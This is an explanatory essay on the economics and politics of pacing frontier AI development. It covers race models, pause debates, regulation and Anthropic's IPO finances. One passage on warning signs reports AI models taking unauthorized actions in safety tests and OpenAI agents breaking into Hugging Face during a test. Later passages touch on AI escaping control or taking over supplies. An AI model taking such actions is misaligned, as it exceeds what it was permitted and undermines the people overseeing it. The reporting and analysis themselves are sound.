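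The follower races even in the pattern meant to represent restraint, because closing the gap raises its profits without adding any risk. The danger depends only on how capable the leading firm is. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would be less willing to wait for it. So if the model is right, a trailing company that builds at full speed during a slowdown is not necessarily undermining it. The leader's main difficulty is that it can't be sure the follower will slow down once they are level.

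Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger compares with the profits from going faster. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. They ask when each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

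- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For instance, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A disaster costs them only their future profits, so a risk below the cutoff could still be far too high for everyone else. According to the paper, firms would find it easier to sustain pacing if they took society's losses into account.

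Hassabis and Amodei seem to describe the range between the cutoffs. In that range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if its rival always races. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that races immediately gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit. If it paces until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396. The slowdown adds a short period of safety but gives up the lead. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off, a small loss but enough to keep a firm racing if it cares only about profit.

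Faster progress in safety helps by making pacing possible in more circumstances and racing stable in fewer. But the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as AI could, if danger increases in proportion to the leader's distance beyond safety. A racing firm then pulls ahead of safety very slowly, so it gains little over pacing, but the added danger that would deter it is also small. If even the smallest step beyond safety brought a substantial fixed danger, fast enough progress in safety would end the racing equilibrium.

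The analysis so far assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately, but the paper also considers what happens if a new model stays hidden until its release. Suppose it stays hidden for six months and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. If the danger is moderate, firms will keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who tracks a company's unreleased models could shorten or remove the delay.

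Armstrong and colleagues found that information could be dangerous, but here it supports restraint. The results differ because of what the firms learn and whether they can act on it. A team that must choose its safety level once is tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind. If firms can keep adjusting, they can speed up when they learn that a rival has, so the rival has less reason to speed up in the first place. An evaluator inside a company would probably reveal both kinds of information.

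### Not knowing where the danger begins

The firms in this model know exactly how far they can safely go. Laboratory games suggest that restraint may be much harder without that knowledge. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups deal with a dangerous threshold. In such games, players decide how much of their own money to contribute toward preventing a disaster, and everyone suffers a large loss if the group contributes too little.

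Players were almost certain to cooperate when they knew where the threshold was, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. But cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg say this is because a known threshold creates a coordination game, in which people want to do their part if others do theirs, while an uncertain one brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

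Suppose ten players must contribute 100 between them or lose 80 each, and nine have already paid 10. The tenth player saves 80 by paying the last 10. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. The same payment then reduces the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth only 8 to the tenth player. It would do better to keep its 10, even though the payment is worth 80 to the group.

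If the required total were somewhere between 75 and 125 instead, the payment would reduce the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. That would be worth 16 to the player who made it, so paying would make sense again. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted a dividing line of this sort and found in the laboratory that players' behavior differed sharply on either side of it. Learning a little more about a threshold may therefore change nothing unless it reduces the uncertainty enough to cross that line.

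Uncertainty about the threshold also led players to do less than they said they would. They pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged, whereas the three amounts matched closely when players knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's model suggests that countries could agree it would be best to keep carbon dioxide in the air below 350 parts per million and still end up above 550.

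*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Uncertainty about timing may have different effects. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied groups that did not know when they would have to reach their target. Players responded more to what others had given, but the differences between large and small contributors also grew.

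Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous or when we will reach it. Climate negotiators have numbers to argue about. Hurlstone, White and Newell say in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that the Paris Agreement's two targets, 1.5°C and well below 2°C, reflect deep uncertainty about the threshold for dangerous warming. Nobody has a comparable number for AI capabilities. A test that identified a specific dangerous ability could help companies coordinate, but only if they believed that it marked a real danger. If they thought the threshold was arbitrary, they would still be tempted to cross it.

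Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their players that the game was about climate, so the results could apply to other shared dangers. The players could save money by contributing less, but they were not in a technology race, and nobody could win a prize by reaching the threshold first. A prize for speed would add to the temptation, so these experiments may underestimate how hard restraint would be for AI companies. But the players risked only modest sums, and people might behave more carefully if they thought their lives were at stake.

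### What makes it easier to hold back

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five factors that help rivals cooperate. Each corresponds to a number in the assurance game above.

| Factor | What it means when L = 350 |
|---|---|
| High trust | A company thinks its rival is likely to hold |
| Shared upside | Both holding pays more than 42 |
| Low exposure | A lone holder loses less than 33.2 |
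| Low advantage | A lone racer gets less than 37.2 |
| Shared downside | Both racing costs more than 30 |

Their rule is that a company should hold back if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks its rival is to hold. When L is 350, a company gains 4.8 by holding if its rival holds and loses 3.2 by holding if its rival races, so it should hold if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. That threshold is 89% when L is 310 and about 9% when L is 380. Companies that bear more of the harm therefore need less trust to hold back. When L is 100, racing is more profitable even if a company is certain its rival will hold.

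Laws and markets can change these payoffs. Fines and lawsuits make it less profitable to race alone, and customers who pay more for safe products make it less costly to hold back alone. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not dropped their safety precautions to compete. Companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The pressures seemed weaker for AI when Askell and colleagues wrote, because customers couldn't easily judge how safe a system was, harm could fall on people who had never bought it, and regulators had little information.

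They add that both trust and distrust can be self-reinforcing. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return. An action that requires sacrifice should be more convincing than a statement, so Anthropic's six-week delay is probably better evidence to OpenAI of its intentions than a speech about pacing would be. But if OpenAI used those weeks to get ahead, Anthropic would have less reason to try again.

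*Racing to Ruin*, the paper that begins with Hassabis and Amodei, examines what happens when each firm suspects that the other will never stop. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, so one that wrongly trusts its rival to stop cannot rejoin the race. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. With more trust, they might both stop immediately or both race to disaster, since either is an equilibrium. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

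Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news travels slowly, both may stop immediately, because it is dangerous to keep racing while waiting for proof. If news travels somewhat faster, waiting becomes safer, so each firm waits for the other to stop and neither does. If news travels faster still, stopping first becomes less risky, since a willing rival will quickly follow. The example assumes that racing is extremely dangerous, which is why such slight trust can be enough. Still, it suggests that a small improvement in monitoring could make things worse, even if a larger one would help.

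### More companies, more rounds and different beliefs

Most of these models have just two players, but there are about five frontier companies, which makes trust harder. If a company thinks each of its four rivals has a 90% chance of holding back, and their choices are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four will. The number of companies may matter less if they can all see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh explain in their July paper that the last firm still developing AI would stop once the danger was high enough. The second-to-last firm can foresee this and stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each firm before it, however many there are.

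Even then, competition makes the firms go further than either would alone. With one set of the paper's numbers, a firm would stop at a technology level of about 1.9 if its rival had never started, but two evenly matched firms could continue to about 3.5, even though each could see everything the other did.

Real companies also face the same choice repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma with L = 100 again for each new generation of models. Each holds until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 20.2 once but loses 27 in every round that follows. Leaving aside the chance that a catastrophe ends the game early, holding is the better choice as long as each round matters at least 43% as much to the company as the one before. If the other company takes two rounds to detect the racing, that threshold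 rises to 65%.

Askell and colleagues think one-round games make people too pessimistic, but they acknowledge that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round. If a company believes its next model will start runaway recursive self-improvement and decide the race for good, it won't worry about retaliation afterward. The belief that makes people most afraid of racing could therefore also make it harder for them to stop.

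In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with help from AI, Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic. Dasdan draws on standard results in game theory to list what repeated play needs to sustain cooperation: patient players, no final round, and actions that everyone can observe. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. The September model suggests that firms can sometimes keep pacing without perfect observation if they discover cheating soon enough.

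The models also simplify what companies want and what they know. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they find this implausible and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Employees and executives may hold back because they don't want to hurt anyone. But companies can fail to cooperate without meaning to if they don't foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. If an agreement is vague, rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken it.

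Disagreement about risk can prevent cooperation even when everyone understands the agreement. Suppose that in the assurance game with L = 350, one company thinks every chance of catastrophe is half as large as the other believes. By its own estimate, the doubter gets 46 if both hold but 63.6 if it races alone. If its rival races, it gets 10 by racing too and loses 11.6 by holding. It will therefore race whatever the other company does. The worried company can predict this, so it races as well, because it would lose 30 by racing and 33.2 by holding.

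Both companies would still prefer that both held back. Even the doubter expects 46 from mutual restraint and 10 from a race. The doubter would race even if the worried company's promises were completely believable, but evidence that the danger was real might change its mind.

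## Does everyone agree that holding back would be good?

Even the doubting company in that example would accept a binding agreement, because it expects to do better if neither company races, but many real people would refuse one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants a slower pace. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals, so the other two would count against a pause even if every company and country joined it.

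Amodei's more modest slowdown has not won much support either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think he would slow AI far too much, and others far too little.

### The cost of a late cure

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about what AI can do, slowing it down would leave more families in that position.

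If AI would lead to a drug that saves a million lives a year, and slowing AI by a year delayed the drug by a year, a million more people would die. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. The toll of delay would be much higher if AI did as much as Amodei hopes. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more.

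| Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk needed if a catastrophe would kill everyone | Cut needed if it would kill 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 0.0125 points | 1 point |
| 30 million lives | 0.375 points | 30 points |

The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. If a year of safety work removed a tenth of a 5% risk, the risk would fall by half a percentage point, enough to justify delaying even the broader cures. If the risk were only 0.5%, removing a tenth of it would justify delaying the single drug but not the broader cures.

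The same calculation applies to economic growth. If AI would eventually double the world's income, a year's delay costs one year of the extra income. A catastrophe that ended civilization would cost the whole doubled income every year. Over 50 years, that loss would be 100 times the cost of the delay, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would make up for the delay.

These calculations are crude. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller cut in risk. A year's delay to AI might delay a cure by less than a year, because drugs still have to go through trials and researchers could keep using existing models. But if nobody uses the extra time well, the delay leads to more deaths without reducing the risk.

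### Would a pause only store up progress?

Some people who worry about AI think a pause could make it more dangerous. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas during the pause, so the first company to train a model afterward could skip several steps at once. Safety researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang, and some of them raised it as an objection to Grace's case for slowing down.

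Suppose that every year the computing power available for training doubles, and better methods double what each unit of it can achieve. After a two-year pause, a company could train a model with 16 times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the pause, it would probably have built several models in between, and people could have learned from each. At the same rates, a six-week delay would add only about 17%.

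One way to prevent an overhang is to stop making the chips, though people would still have new ideas. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who now runs Evitable, a group campaigning against the race to superintelligence, suggests this as the most robust way to end the race. Another way, which Amodei prefers, is to limit what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. A regulator could then raise the limit in steps, however many chips were available. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific values for these limits.

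Pausing releases alone would do little about chips or ideas. According to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had released. If so, the public may already be facing a jump in capability.

### Learning by building

Amodei thinks that pausing AI in 2023, when campaigners first called for it, would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

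Amodei also argues that a company has to build frontier models to influence how others build them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this effect but doesn't think it justifies Anthropic racing to the front, which also pushes its rivals to race. Amodei himself says a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

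Krueger is less hopeful about how much researchers will learn by continuing to build AI. They have spent over a decade trying to give AI systems the right goals, test them for safety and understand how they make decisions. He says they have no plan that would solve these problems in any known time, even with an infinite budget. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also weakens his own argument. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about much stronger models from today's.

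Still, researchers probably can't make a system safe without studying something like it. That is a good reason to keep working with existing models, but a weaker reason to build the next one immediately. Anthropic's 14-day wait reflects this difference by letting safety researchers use a new model while barring people working on its successor from using it.

### Who would hold the switch?

Enforcing a limit on AI requires giving someone the power to stop AI projects, and they might abuse it. Mattila, a skeptic of doomsday scenarios who interviewed Krueger in 2026, says that controls like those Krueger wants would give governments "extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise". He accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, but thinks it is not obvious that intelligent software threatens humanity's existence, so people who want to restrict basic freedoms should have to prove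 their case. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office" and complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

However, the US government already uses power of this kind, with few rules to restrain it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. A law that specified who may stop a model, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal could leave officials less room for favoritism.

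Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would tightly restrain officials. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Protections against abuse by officials can therefore make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

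Krueger also worries about concentrated power, but he expects the race itself to cause it. He says that if AI took everyone's jobs, the owners of AI companies might be the only people with any power left. Anyone who opposes giving governments a switch because power is dangerous has to explain why power would be safer with those owners.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have suspected for years that Anthropic warns of danger to shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he attacked a plan for an AI oversight body that he said both Amodei and Hassabis supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers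 wait in line for licenses, and predicted similar queues for testing models.

In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, explains how regulatory capture would work. He imagines established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Similarly, Anthropic can pay for tests and compliance staff that a ten-person startup can't afford. If the rules also suppressed open-weight models, businesses that use them would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

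Some of Amodei's critics want more regulation but don't want him to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

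Although Amodei's motives are hard to check, anyone can see which companies his rules would cover. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June applies to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Miller's ten-person startup would be exempt unless it passed one of those financial thresholds, which for revenue would mean more than $50 million per employee. In a passage quoted by the conservative blog Hot Air, Amodei says the regulation he has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

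Sacks wrote that the computing threshold in the October draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to a criticism that Hot Air reproduces, today's largest models take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If training a model at 10^27 FLOP cost $1 billion, training one at 10^25 would cost about $10 million at the same price per FLOP, which a well-funded startup could afford. A law with only the computing threshold would cover that startup, but one that also kept the framework's condition about money would not. Sacks's objection therefore holds only if lawmakers drop that condition or set it too low.

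Size can't be the only test of which companies the rules cover, though. In its framework, Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold could cover a small company, but exempting one that built something dangerous would defeat the purpose of the law. Rules can also hurt companies they don't cover, such as a startup that relies on an open-weight model whose developer can no longer publish new versions.

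The October draft gives more support to a different charge of capture, that Anthropic wants rules too weak to restrain it. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that this excludes harms such as AI-powered fraud. It also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hashim adds that the outside evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audits.

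This draft would do little to keep small companies out, but it would protect large ones from stricter rules, which would also be regulatory capture. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the bill's language on overriding state laws. Amodei's November essay then called for much stronger legislation. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills. He suggested testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

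### Is the danger exaggerated?

In May 2025, Sacks called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss legitimate worries, but said people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The computer scientist Robert Fisher, in *What do we want from AI?*, expects AI to be mostly a useful tool that helps people do things "10% better". He calls *Terminator* scenarios exciting movie themes but unrealistic in the near to medium term. He still wants people to be able to overrule AI decisions, and expects governments to regulate AI eventually, as they have other fields.

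People who hold this view can point out that none of the incidents the companies have reported caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. They can also use an argument from Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that laws written too early risked imposing pointless requirements and missing the most important dangers. For that reason, Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also want broader regulation, but they don't claim that the danger is small. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but would not address problems such as surveillance and the market power of large technology companies. They propose an expert agency that would enforce safety testing, protect data and encourage competition.

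Warning signs have appeared, though the damage has been limited. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Critics of similar experiments say researchers trap models into misbehaving by putting them in artificial situations. Amodei replied in January 2026, in a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, that ordinary training may contain the same traps and that developers may recognize them only afterward. OpenAI's agents were also in an artificial test when they broke into Hugging Face, a real company.

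Fisher cites a survey of 4,000 AI researchers. About half saw more benefits than risks, and another 30% thought the two were balanced. These answers don't show that the researchers considered a catastrophe unlikely enough to ignore. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think a 5% chance of extinction is intolerable.

### The case for a complete halt

Krueger believes that, on the current trajectory, human extinction is "more likely than not". He helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, but soon left because he couldn't keep campaigning in public and thought the institute's safety tests would give people false assurance. He wants international limits on what AI can do, enforced mainly by the United States and China. Sanders argues for a halt by saying that a driver racing toward a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas.

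If Krueger is right about the odds of catastrophe, pacing is a poor compromise. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn how to avoid disaster, and he thinks the research needed could take decades or never succeed. But his estimate may be far too high. He admits that nobody knows how the catastrophe would happen, and Mattila thinks people should see a convincing account before they give up so much freedom and possible benefit. Krueger answers that AI could come to control weapons, factories and supplies that people need to survive, and that companies that kept humans in charge would lose to competitors that didn't.

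Zvi, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question matters because Amodei's position is unclear. In January 2026, he said he would prefer a pause that all his competitors joined. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In November, Amodei called a pause undesirable. He may want everyone to slow down but not to stop. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi doubts that he would find out in time.

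### When sincere people can't make a deal

Suppose two governments accept the earlier estimate that a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and care equally about everyone. One thinks the delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. The other thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, saving 8 million. The first government expects a net gain of 50 million lives and the second a net loss of 22 million. Inspectors and penalties can't resolve this disagreement, because they guard against cheating and the second government objects to the delay itself.

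A shorter delay may not help either. If its drawbacks and benefits shrink in proportion, the second government will object to six weeks for the same reason it objects to a year. A conditional agreement might work better, with the delay beginning only if a test finds a specific dangerous ability. The second government expects the test to find nothing, so it seems to give up little by signing, and if it is wrong, the result gives it a reason to change its mind. But both governments have to trust the test, so Westover and Sheffield's argument that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers is a problem for this kind of deal as well as for case-by-case approval.

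People who fear AI most may also reject a weak agreement. Hashim warns that Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger regulation later. Suppose a weak law would cut the risk by one point and a strong law by five, but passing the weak one would lower the chance of getting the strong one from 40% to 10%. Holding out for the strong law would then cut the risk by two points on average, and accepting the weak one by 1.4. Someone who believed those numbers would vote against the weak law, as would people who think AI needs no new law.

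## How strong is the pull of profit?

A frontier AI company that slows down gives up money, and since late 2026 outsiders have had a better idea of how much. On November 19, Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering on record. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic sells little except AI. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to possible investors, therefore gives an unusually clear view of what holding back would cost.

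### Why waiting is expensive

A frontier company pays for a model long before it can sell it. Training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company must also reserve chips and data centers years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceXAI, the rival developer also known as xAI. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing power has been delivered, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

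Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives $475 billion over the next decade, mostly under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives roughly $800 billion, and EconoTimes gave $900.9 billion on the day of the listing. These sources may have counted different contracts or read different versions of the prospectus. Spending on AI across the whole industry could top $1 trillion in 2026, according to estimates cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

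A company with bills like these saves little by slowing down. In six weeks, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $4.3 billion, whether or not it uses the chips to train a new model. It can use them to serve customers or study safety instead, but it eventually has to use them for something that makes money.

Investors have also paid for expected growth. On November 24, they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 11% of its sales. If its annual sales and that margin stayed the same, it would need more than 360 years to earn $1.5 trillion. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, told the paper that slower data center construction could slow Anthropic's development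 and so reduce its future revenue and valuation.

To grow, a company needs a model that customers prefer to its rivals' models. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, while published figures imply that it rose nearly 150% in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had struggled earlier in the year to sell its coding agent while Anthropic's Claude Code was prominent. The two companies' growth rates measure slightly different things, and Brockman credited several years of investment rather than any single product, but customers still moved a great deal of money in a few months.

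WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart in model quality, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He has a reason to make caution sound damaging, so his estimates may be high. But if a lead lasts three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it.

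The company keeps all the extra sales from releasing a model six weeks early, but most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. This is why L was low in the two-company example.

### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Bloomberg reported a further $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter. In August, one unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized sales had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

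Some of these figures are more reliable than others. US rules require auditors to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, but companies can add accounts for part of a year that no auditor has fully examined.

| Figure | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | From the prospectus, but probably unaudited |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7 billion | From the prospectus, but probably unaudited |
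| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Early and probably unaudited |
| Annual run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The third-quarter figure gives a run rate of about $67 billion, which makes the unnamed source's number believable.

Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. It had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand.

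Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of a few weeks. If it paid only the SpaceXAI bill, its cash would last about three and a half years. But its commitments total about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash, so it needs sales to keep growing. A long period in which customers preferred a rival might threaten the company.

### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic warns in the risk section of its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches recounts. It also disclosed there that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. The disclosure came five weeks before Amodei's November essay, in which he announced a delay.

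As Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wants lawmakers to limit how fast this same research can go. The two positions are compatible, because a company that is afraid to slow down alone may still want a law that slows everyone. But an investor who believed the prospectus would want Anthropic to do this research as fast as the law allowed.

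Investors cannot easily insist that Anthropic put profit first, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh other interests too. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) list what the directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delay a model can defend the decision by citing the second and third considerations. Anthropic warns investors that these duties may conflict with its financial performance and affect the value of their shares.

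The legal form does less to make directors slow down. It allows them to consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special class of shares through which the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to profits.

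Anthropic's seven founders control most other votes. A company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of the voting power, so they would win any such vote even if every public shareholder opposed them. The Los Angeles Times objects that the public has "zero voice" in running the company. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but the same arrangement would also prevent shareholders who wanted Anthropic to move faster from voting the founders out.

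The founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The trustees have no money at stake, but they depend on the restraint of founders and employees who would lose a lot if the share price fell. Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha report in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* that the founders' combined wealth was $166 billion at the end of the first day of trading. If it was all in Anthropic shares, a 1% fall would cost them about $1.7 billion.

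Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said before the listing that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to value the shares less. If it did, demand from others made up for it. Investors asked for seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

OpenAI also reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board and took a stake of about 26% at that time. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the foundation becomes richer when the company it oversees rises in value, though it can spend those gains on good causes.

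Altman decided against listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. In September he called it an "ill-advised moment", saying the company had much to do on safety, alignment and working with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Brockman has since said OpenAI could list in 2027. By waiting, OpenAI avoids a share price that reacts every day to its decisions. But it still has private investors who expect a return, and customers who can leave for Anthropic.

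### What a six-week delay costs

If Anthropic stopped selling anything for six weeks, which it has no plan to do, it would immediately lose about $7.5 billion in sales at a rate of $65 billion a year, or nearly $7.8 billion based on the third-quarter figure.

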